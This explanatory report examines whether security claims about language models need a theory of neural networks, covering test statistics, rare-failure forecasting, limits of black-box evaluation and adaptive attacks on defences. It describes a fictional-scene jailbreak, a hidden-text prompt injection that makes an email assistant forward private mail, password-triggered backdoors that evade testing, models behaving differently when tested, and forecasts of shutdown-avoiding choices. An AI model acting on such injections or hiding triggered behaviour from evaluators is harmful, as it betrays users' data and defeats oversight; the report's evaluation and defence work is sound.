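# Is a theory of neural networks needed to claim that a language model is secure?

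## The dispute, and what a security claim says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do programs that write software or answer email on a person's behalf. The companies that build the models train them to refuse some requests, test whether the refusals hold, and then describe the model as safe or secure enough to release. Most of the evidence for that description is that the model passed the tests. Nobody can yet explain in general why a model gives the answers it does, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that a claim of security needs a theory of how neural networks learn and compute. Others think that careful experiment is enough, or that security should come from the software and people around the model, so that the model's own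 behavior matters less.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network. Text is converted to numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, called artificial neurons, that send signals to units in the next layer through connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, usually stay fixed while people use the model, but the signals, called activations, change with every input. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, uses the example of BERT, a 2018 model with more than 100 million weights, whose larger version has 24 layers. The largest models since then have many times more weights.

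An algorithm sets the network's weights, rather than a person. Developers first run the network over an enormous amount of text, and after each guess at the next word, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions. So the developers adjust the weights again, using examples of good answers and ratings from people who compare answers. This later stage, called fine-tuning, produces most of a model's tendency to refuse requests. When someone uses the model, it receives a prompt, which contains the user's question, any documents that come with it, and usually standing instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see.

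The developer, at least, can inspect all of this. Given the text "I like my coffee with cream and", anyone who has the weights can compute how active each neuron becomes and how probable the model makes "sugar", "salt" or "soap" as the next word. But without running the model again, they cannot use the weights to say how it will treat a whole class of other sentences. Trott argues that an explanation has to compress, just as a map is useful because it leaves out most of the territory. A list of a hundred million numbers leaves out nothing, so by that standard it is not an explanation.

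Medicine and many other useful fields work with incomplete explanations. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen gives two reasons why neural networks are a worse case. First, researchers have no settled way to tell whether a language model's strange answer comes from a few neurons, the interaction between layers, the training text or the training algorithm, whereas a biologist can usually tell whether a question is about molecules, cells or organisms. Second, the quantities inside a network have no obvious meaning. An electron has mass and charge, but a layer produces a long row of numbers that no one chose, and researchers have to work out what they track.

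A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A user who asks outright how to make a poison may be refused, then get the recipe by asking for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it to an apprentice. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on the examples the developer supplied and on an unknown range of other requests. Without an account of where that range ends, the developer and everyone else have to find its limits by trial and error.

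### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a model secure or insecure can be making claims of very different strength. The model might be, for example, an assistant that reads a person's email and can send replies.

A researcher sends an email assistant a message with a line in white text that tells it to forward the last ten emails to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads. One success is enough to support the researcher's claim that the attack works, even if nobody knows why it worked.

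The company might claim instead that the assistant's failure rate on a particular kind of input is below some figure *p*. For example, it might claim that the assistant leaks information in fewer than one in 100,000 messages of the sort its customers received last month. Supporting this claim takes a large random sample of such mail and some arithmetic about sample size. It also requires no theory of the network, but the claim applies only to mail like the mail sampled.

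Or the company might claim that an outsider cannot make the assistant forward private mail if the outsider can only send emails, has never seen the assistant's standing instructions and gets a thousand attempts. This is a security claim in the strict sense, meaning a claim that a specified kind of attacker with specified means cannot make the system do a specified harmful thing. The description of the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and budget is the threat model. The claim covers every email that such an attacker could write, including those nobody has thought of yet.

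A low failure rate on a random sample of last month's mail doesn't show that the email assistant is secure, because attackers choose what to send. An attacker who finds a fault that occurs once in ten million ordinary messages may be able to trigger it every time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm, and explicitly excludes intentional harm. The email assistant could be safe by this definition and still fail the first time someone tries to steal from its user.

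### What observation and proof can each establish

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) examines the logic of the claim that no attacker can succeed, using passwords as its main example. Let Y be the set of all systems that will never suffer the bad outcome. A successful attack shows that a system is outside Y, but no observation can show that a system is in Y, because membership depends on the future. Herley reports that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password is secure, and it doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

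Herley concludes from this that we can refute a claim that a defence is sufficient for security, but not a claim that it is necessary. If a defence is sufficient, every system that has it is secure, so a single break-in at a defended system refutes the claim. If it is necessary, every secure system has it. Refuting that would take a secure system without the defence, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley thinks this is why security advice only grows, since a new attack can give a reason to add a measure but no event can show that a measure is unnecessary.

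The result also applies to the claim that no language model is secure unless somebody has a theory of it. This is a claim of necessity, and no observation could count against it. People who think a theory is needed should instead claim that without one, nobody has good grounds for *saying* that a model is secure. That claim is about evidence, so it can be debated by examining what each kind of evidence supports.

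Herley's argument also leaves some room for narrower claims, because the problem it raises is with claims about an open-ended future. Anyone can check a claim such as "Nobody will get private mail out of this assistant during a 90-day public contest" on day 91, but the claim covers only those 90 days and the people who entered.

Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that neither observation nor proof can show a real system to be immune to attack. They separate inductive statements, which generalise from observations and which a later observation can overturn, from deductive statements, which follow with certainty from axioms. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but its certainty extends only to the mathematical object it describes. For example, cryptographers proved the security of a variant of SSH, the protocol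 that administrators use to log in to distant computers. Other researchers then attacked it by watching how real implementations reported errors, which the proof's model of the system had left out. Even "a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key" implies nothing about outcomes without an assumption about the world, such as that the attacker is guessing keys and not stealing them. Only observation can show how far a property of the mathematical system holds for the real one.

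Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts most of this but is more hopeful about what to do next. His best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof covered confidentiality, meaning that one program could not read another's secrets. Spectre, a later attack, recovers secrets from tiny timing differences that arise when a processor runs instructions ahead of time on a guess. The proof's logic contained no mistake, but its definition of confidentiality did not include timing. Böhme takes this to mean that a proof guarantees stated properties, within a stated model of the software, under stated assumptions, and that each successful attack shows which of these needs repair. Each repair makes the proof match the machine more closely. He still advises assuming that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable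 flaws.

The seL4 team could write down a formal definition of confidentiality and amend it later, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model. Nguyen observes that formal verification mostly works where someone can state precisely what counts as correct, and that even then it scales badly to modern networks. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on inductive evidence to claim that the model itself is secure.

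### What people mean by theory

In this report, a theory is a general account that predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. A purely empirical study measures behaviour without relying on any account of why it occurs. People call very different things theories, so they often misunderstand one another.

Nguyen's best examples of accounts of training are the mathematics of networks whose layers grow infinitely wide, and scaling laws. The first predicts how large the weight adjustments should be as a model grows. Scaling laws are smooth curves relating a model's final prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These curves hold over many orders of magnitude, and some researchers see in such results the beginnings of a general science of how networks learn. The predictions are real, but they concern an average over a great deal of text, not a model's response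 to a single prompt such as a jailbreak.

An account of the task starts from the data. For example, image classifiers recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. Someone who knew only that cows in photographs usually stand on grass could have predicted this without examining any network, because a classifier can often get the label right by detecting grass. Accounts of a model's internals start from the network instead. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, is an account of this kind.

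A certificate is a different kind of result, a mathematical proof that one network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, a certificate might establish that an image classifier gives a picture the same label after any alteration smaller than a fixed amount. A certificate has the same form as a security claim, with the set of inputs in place of the attacker's means, which explains much of its appeal. Finally, there are impossibility theorems, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. A similar theorem about defences could refute a whole family of security claims without anyone running an attack, but it could not establish that a particular model is secure.

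Trott distinguishes behaviourist from internalist study of language models, a distinction easily confused with the one between theory and experiment. In behaviourist study, researchers choose inputs, record the model's outputs and infer what it can and cannot do, as a cognitive psychologist does with people. Internalist study looks at activations, as a neuroscientist does. Behaviourists run black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, while internalists gather white-box evidence from the weights or the activity inside. Either kind of study can be done with or without a theory. For example, a carefully designed behavioural experiment can test a prediction about what the model has learned, and a measurement of activations can be left unexplained. Trott's example is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to find out whether, say, parts of speech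 can be read off from them. They can be in BERT's early layers, but Trott notes that this doesn't show that BERT uses the information later on.

### From the alchemy talk to three positions

The public dispute over theory began in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and the computer scientist Ben Recht received the Test of Time award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, a stock of tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. Yann LeCun of Facebook objected, as Synced (2017) reported that month. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and, worse, wrong. He pointed out that engineers had the telescope before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also argued that the demand for theory had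 done harm by leading researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because training was not guaranteed to settle on a solution. He compared sticking to methods one can prove things about to looking for lost keys under the street light because the light is better there.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. LeCun granted that the field needed a better understanding of its methods. Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi had mainly meant "rigour" as better experiments, controlled like those in physics, instead of "trying things until they work". The next spring, Hutson reported in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators had followed the talk with a paper that documented cases and proposed remedies.

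Nobody in this exchange was talking about attackers, so LeCun's history gives only limited support to a security claim. A buyer whose steam engine ran well for a year had learned most of what he wanted to know, because no one was searching for the one combination of valve settings that would burst the boiler. Cryptography is a closer parallel, since codes have always had attackers. In Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher describes telling students that their subject resembled alchemy before Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it foundations.

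By 2024 the complaint had become a research programme. Anwar and colleagues list 18 foundational challenges for language models, with more than 200 research questions, and sort the challenges into three groups, one of which is scientific understanding. They use "assurance" to mean any evidence that a system is safe or aligned (trying to do what its developer intends), and they count behavioural tests, explanations of a model's internals and responsible development practice as sources of it, alongside scientific understanding.

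Worden (2026) argues most firmly that a theory is needed, in *AI and World Models*, a draft from the Active Inference Institute. He says engineers test a device to confirm a theory of it, and the theory then covers the cases they did not test. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking them up in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, it could fail the 121st, because nothing connects one entry in the table to the next. He thinks the same is true of a neural network, because the only complete theory of it is the list of its weights, and the only way to use that list is to run the network. In his view, a network that passes a test has passed that test "and nothing more".

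This is too strong as it stands. If somebody drew the 120 multiplications at random from those that users will actually enter, then 120 successes are decent evidence that errors are not common, wherever the table came from. Worden discusses in a footnote how repeated successes might add up, but only for the hypothesis that the multiplier is right about every pair of numbers. He also allows that deploying a network might be justified if it diagnoses patients better than doctors do in the same circumstances, and it is hard to see how anyone would learn this except from test cases. And although the full list of weights is very long, a shorter account can still predict some things, as scaling laws already do. But the argument still mostly holds against a security claim, because the attacker chooses the 121st multiplication.

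It is harder to find anyone who argues outright that experiment suffices for security. LeCun comes closest, but he was defending the invention of methods. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, says that in practice the industry uses testing and monitoring in place of an understanding that nobody has. Böhme gives the most developed version for security in general, a cycle in which researchers look for evidence against a defence, repair both the system and the defence, and start again. He says explicitly that this process never gives a final verdict on a defence, however well the defence scores on a benchmark. On his account, experiment produces a record of attacks survived and flaws fixed, which is much weaker than proof that no attacker can succeed but may be enough for many purposes.

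The remaining position, which Worden also holds, is that the security claim can rest on the system around the network. He thinks a usable theory of a large network is impossible in principle, so he wants to enclose the network in a guardrail that we do have a theory of and that can veto whatever the network proposes. He prefers a world model, a program that forecasts the consequences of an action before anyone takes it, written as conventional or symbolic software so that engineers can prove things about it. He adds that it would have to forecast how people and institutions react as well as how objects move. That would be hard, since there is no tractable theory of people and institutions either.

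## What a passed test can establish

Suppose the company behind the email assistant sends it 520 emails with hidden instructions, and the assistant leaks nothing. The company can work out how much to conclude from this mostly by arithmetic, which doesn't depend on how the assistant works inside.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the assistant's true failure rate, meaning the fraction of all such emails on which it would leak. If the company picks its test emails at random from that population and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *p* and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would give less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small,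 ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so this highest rate is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* clean trials is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The confidence describes the test, not the assistant, because it means that an assistant with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have leaked at least once in 19 out of 20 tests of this size.

For 520 emails the bound is 0.58%, or 0.57% (one in 174) without the approximation. A company that wants to claim fewer than one leak in 100,000 messages needs about 300,000 trials without a leak, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. One leak in *n* trials raises the bound only to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim about a rate can still hold after a failure. The same calculations apply to Worden's table of multiplications or a human secretary.

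The two conditions are harder to meet than they look. Test sets for language models often consist of a few templates with many variations, and a model that resists one variation will probably resist the next, so 520 such prompts provide less information than 520 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 3.4. The 520 emails would count as about 150, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, but ignoring the correlation certainly makes the bound too low.

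Kaur also gives an example of how easily readers can lose track of what is being counted. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials.

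A judge, usually another language model, also has to decide whether each response was a failure. If the judge misses half of the leaks, *n* trials with no detected leaks only bound the true leak rate at about 6/*n*.

### Why a low failure rate is not security

If an assistant leaks on 0.1% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. The 520 clean trials don't establish that the leak rate is as low as 0.1%. At the highest rate consistent with those trials, the same attacker has a more than 99% chance of success.

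The company can also work backward from an acceptable risk to the number of trials it needs. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, it needs a failure rate under about one in 20,000, and it needs about 58,000 trials without a failure to show that. As a rule of thumb, the defender has to test nearly sixty times as often as the attacker will try.

Even this overstates the defender's security, because it assumes that the attacker draws emails at random from the same population as the tests, and real attackers choose what to send. A security claim therefore needs a reason to expect that the test results will hold for the emails an attacker would write.

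### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur mainly asks how much a clean record should change the mind of someone deciding whether to release a model. Kaur compares two hypotheses, for example that a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000, or to one in 2,000. If *p* is the higher rate and *s* the lower, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − *s*)ⁿ under the second. The first chance divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio, and a rational observer should multiply the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis by it. A ratio of 1 means that the result was not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

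AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 0.1% failure rate is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as a model with a 0.05% rate (0.999/0.9995 to the power of 520). Someone who began with even odds would therefore still think the worse rate 44% likely after a perfect score, which is little reason to release the model. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, however, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 7%. So Kaur disagrees with critics who call safety benchmarks worthless. They are good evidence about common failures and nearly useless about rare ones, and anyone can calculate in advance how the evidence weakens as failures become rarer.

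| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come out clean | Chance that 100,000 prompts all come out clean | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of this rate against half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | under 0.1% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 36.8% | 138,629 |

The evidential ceiling is Kaur's term for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, within a fixed testing budget. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean record can't halve the odds for any failure rate below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. Halving the odds is a mild requirement. Kaur shows that someone who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should want the odds to fall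 by a factor of 100. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that takes 92,097 clean trials. A rate of one in 100,000 might be far too high for a failure that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger prompt sets for such cases and rely on other evidence.

Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that could profit from the idea that large prompt sets aren't enough. But the derivation is a few lines of algebra that a reader can check by hand. A reader might still dispute the inputs. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and the requirement to distinguish a rate from half that rate makes the test harder than it needs to be. Comparing one in 72,000 with zero, instead of with one in 144,000, would halve the number of trials. That would move the boundary by a factor of two, but the argument would still hold.

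Kaur writes that when failures are fairly common, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and that it is 1.4 times as strong at a failure rate of 1% with 520 prompts. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate both results favour the hypothesis that the model fails less often. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should produce about five failures in 520, and one that fails on 0.5% should produce two or three, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. The comparison makes sense for estimating a failure rate, but it is irrelevant to a security claim because, as Herley described, one reproducible failure within the threat model refutes the claim and no number of clean trials proves it.

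### Better attacks instead of more prompts

A model's failure rate depends on how it is tested. A skilled attacker given a week may have a 90% chance of getting mail out of a badly defended version of the email assistant, even if only one in a thousand of the prompts on a standard list would work. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two success rates for an attack procedure, one against an unsafe model and one against a safe one.

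Suppose an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. It then fails with probability 0.1 against the unsafe model and 0.9 against the safe one, so one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three divide them by more than 700. If an unsafe model gives a bad response to one prompt in 1,000 from a fixed set, and a safe model to one in 2,000, a ninefold reduction in the odds takes about 4,400 prompts without a bad response.

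What matters is the gap between the two success rates. A procedure that beats unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 85% of the time sounds formidable, but five failures in a row only divide the odds by about eight, less than one failure of the procedure above. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence at all. Developers and researchers usually report only how often an attack works, and Kaur points out that this number alone can't tell a reader what a failed attack means. (All these percentages are illustrations. Kaur did not measure them for any real procedure.)

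Anyone who uses this has to count trials correctly and measure the two success rates. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, that is one trial. A second trial requires another expert to start again without shared notes. To measure the first success rate, testers can try the procedure on a reference model known to be vulnerable, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on samples that contain the disease. Kaur says that developers often have such models but almost never publish the result.

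The success rate against safe models is harder to measure, because testers would need a model known to be safe. If they are testing whether the target has some piece of dangerous knowledge, they might be able to use a model without it. But no language model is known to resist every prompt injection, so for that flaw testers can only assume an upper limit for the rate and accept weaker evidence. They also have to assume that an attack that works on the reference model would have worked on the real one if it had the same flaw. Two models can have the same flaw in different places, so this is an assumption about how models behave in general, and a theory could help justify it.

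### Lessons from software that must not fail

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with programs that nobody thought mysterious. As computers took over the controls of airliners, regulators wanted the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below about one in a billion per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, estimates how long it would take to confirm such a figure by running the system and waiting for it to fail. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, the average wait for one failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is 114 years.

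Butler and Finelli also looked at ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth, and the decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They extended the line and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take some 340,000 years of running the program at ten inputs a second.

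Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, then two of them should hardly ever fail together. But people make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was. A company that multiplies the failure rate of a language model by the failure rate of a filter placed in front of it assumes the same independence, but an attacker will look for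 a message that gets past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion and explained why debugging yields less and less. Programmers find and fix the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In the testing record of a military-style command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The same concern applies when developers patch a language model by further training, because training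 changes weights throughout the network. Any tests the model passed before the patch were, strictly, tests of a different model.

Engineers understood how the flight software worked and could read every line of it, but testing still couldn't establish the failure rates that regulators wanted. So testing falls short because the claim is so strong, and not only because we don't understand neural networks. Understanding a system helps only if someone can turn it into another kind of evidence, such as a proof.

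Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because it is cheap to run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allow that testing can work for a system that gets its inputs slowly in use but can be tested fast. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar point about ordinary software when they looked back after twenty years. They thought their basic message still held, but they denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. When computers make testing cheap, they wrote, the main doubts are about other things, such as whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. A large AI company can easily afford to run three million prompts, but judging three million answers reliably is harder.

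### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three discards a lot of information because it records each trial only as a pass or a fail. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce 99 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened.

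One forecasting method is based on the idea that the danger lies in the few worst prompts, and that the worst prompt gets worse in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. With 1,000 prompts, a tester can measure how bad the worst one in 100 and the worst one in 1,000 are, then extend the trend to estimate the worst one in 100,000. To make the trend a straight line, the tester transforms each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*) and fits a line through the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. This form fits the data, and it is also what extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century, predicts for the tails of many distributions.

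Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a language model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. They forecast from small subsets and compared the forecasts with the results on larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all their settings, which included subsets of only 100 prompts, the figure was 72%. A forecast that is too low is the dangerous mistake, because it gives the developer false comfort. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

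In most of this work the "harmful answer" was one particular sentence, or a keyword such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas, because the probability of a fixed text can be calculated directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, with 10,000 prompts, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. The method was right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts. The researchers also tried 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how often the worst of these would make a model pick multiple-choice answers in which it gained power or avoided being switched off. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

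A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rule based only on passes and fails could only give the bound "below 3/*n*" here. Jones and colleagues know nothing about what happens inside the model, but their method predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet, so it is a theory in the sense used here, though a modest one about the tail of a distribution.

These forecasts are also extrapolations, like the debugging curves, and the same caution applies. The longest went three orders of magnitude beyond the small sample. Companies handle billions of prompts a day, and Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but haven't checked. They acknowledge that they assume the tested and later prompts come from the same source, and that their simulated attackers never change tactics in response to the model.

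### When tests differ from use

Everything so far has assumed that the test inputs resemble the real ones. In the talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, explains that statistical guarantees hold only for inputs from the distribution the data came from. If the real inputs are mostly of kinds that are rare in the data, the error can be arbitrarily large. Safety engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as a lorry on a motorway, and then collect data from all of it. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no such domain, except in narrow applications. The email assistant might be narrow enough to have one, unlike a chatbot that answers anything.

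Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a measure of text similarity, test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real messages. The test sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they weren't designed to. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

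*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves theorems about this problem. They concern a model that behaves well except on certain inputs, called triggers, which are rare in tests but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow but sold in a snowy region. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, in which case the trigger is the absence of a test.

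Let ε be the share of triggers in the tests, δ their share in use, and *L* how much more harm the model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator draws *m* random samples from the test distribution, sees only the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for at least one of two models, the one with triggers or an otherwise identical one without them.

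If the trigger rate is 0.00001 in tests and 0.5 in use, with 10,000 test samples and *L* = 1, the chance that no sample contains a trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. The error is then at least 0.5/4 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11. If the good model does no harm, the true answer is either 0 or at least 0.5, so an error of 0.11 is serious.

The proof is simpler than the formula suggests. Nine times out of ten the evaluator sees exactly the same outputs from both models. Whatever estimate they then give has to serve for both, and since the two true answers are at least 0.5 apart, it must be badly wrong for one of them. (In fact no estimate can be closer than 0.25 to both, so the bound could be about twice as high.)

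But real testers can choose what to try next instead of only sampling at random, and someone testing the car could drive it to the mountains. Srivastava also has a theorem for evaluators who choose their own inputs, though it is much weaker than a reader might expect from the paper's abstract. Its construction uses a random function to decide which inputs are triggers, so every input has the same small probability ε of being one, and choosing inputs carefully doesn't help. But users then meet triggers just as rarely as the evaluator does. The evaluator's error is at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is about 0.000002 for the numbers above. An evaluator who declares the model harmless will on average be wrong by one part in 100,000, which is too little to hold back a release. Srivastava says explicitly that this construction can't make triggers common in use while keeping them rare in tests.

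Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to show that the error can be large even when the evaluator chooses inputs freely. The assumption concerns trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In the theorem, an input consists of two strings, and it is a trigger if the function turns the second into the first. The people who use the model have the key and can always produce a matching pair, so every input in use is a trigger. The evaluator has no key and no way to compute the function, and could search for a very long time without finding a matching pair by chance. If the evaluator could compute the function, even without the key, the result would not hold, because they could pick any second string and calculate the first.

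The theorem depends on a secret that users know and the evaluator doesn't. A cruder version would be a model that misbehaves whenever a message contains a certain random 40-character password. Someone who built such a model on purpose could get it past any black-box test, which is a good reason to care where a model came from. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar, and Srivastava lists this first among the paper's limitations. For a model that nobody sabotaged, the worrying triggers are more like snow. Testers can find such triggers if they think of them, but thinking of them is difficult.

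### Is it the view inside that helps?

Srivastava's last theorem seems to avoid this problem, and it matters for the larger dispute because it appears to prove that looking inside a model is useful. It assumes the evaluator has a probe that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when a trigger is active and when none is, the theorem implies that the evaluator can estimate the harm in use to within 0.1, with 95% probability, from about 15,400 samples of real use and as many test samples.

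Srivastava's white-box evaluator has two things the black-box evaluators lack, access to the model's internals and access to the deployment distribution. A fair comparison would give a black-box evaluator the same data. Suppose this evaluator draws inputs from real use, scores the harm in each output and takes the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava also relies on, it then needs only 185 samples to reach the same accuracy with the same 95% probability, without a probe or access to the weights. In this comparison, the advantage comes entirely from seeing real use, and the white-box method needs about eighty times as many samples.

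The probe could still be useful if the company can monitor internal activity in real use but can't score the harm, for instance because the emails are private. The evaluator then has to estimate from the test samples how harmful the model is on triggers. But with a trigger rate of 0.00001, there is an 86% chance that 15,400 test samples contain no triggers. The evaluator would then correctly report that triggers are common in use without knowing whether they do any harm, so the theorem's stated accuracy doesn't follow for these numbers. Inspecting models can still help in other ways. A probe that pointed testers to a trigger they hadn't thought of would be very valuable, but the theorem doesn't cover that use.

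A company can sample real use through a small trial release or by monitoring the assistant after launch. This is probably the best remedy for tests that leave out conditions found in real use, and Jones and colleagues suggest it for their forecasts too. It helps much less with attackers, because past emails include only attacks that people have already tried. If the company publishes a new defence, no existing sample will include the emails people then write to get around it.

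## What happens when claimed defences are attacked

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks against defences that had passed their authors' tests, first for image classifiers and later for language models. Most of the defences failed.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier is a neural network that names what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network misidentifies it. Attackers usually find the alteration using the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with a small change in each pixel. They shift every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, then recalculate the gradient and repeat.

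Some researchers tried to detect these pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same algorithm at the network with the detector built in, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

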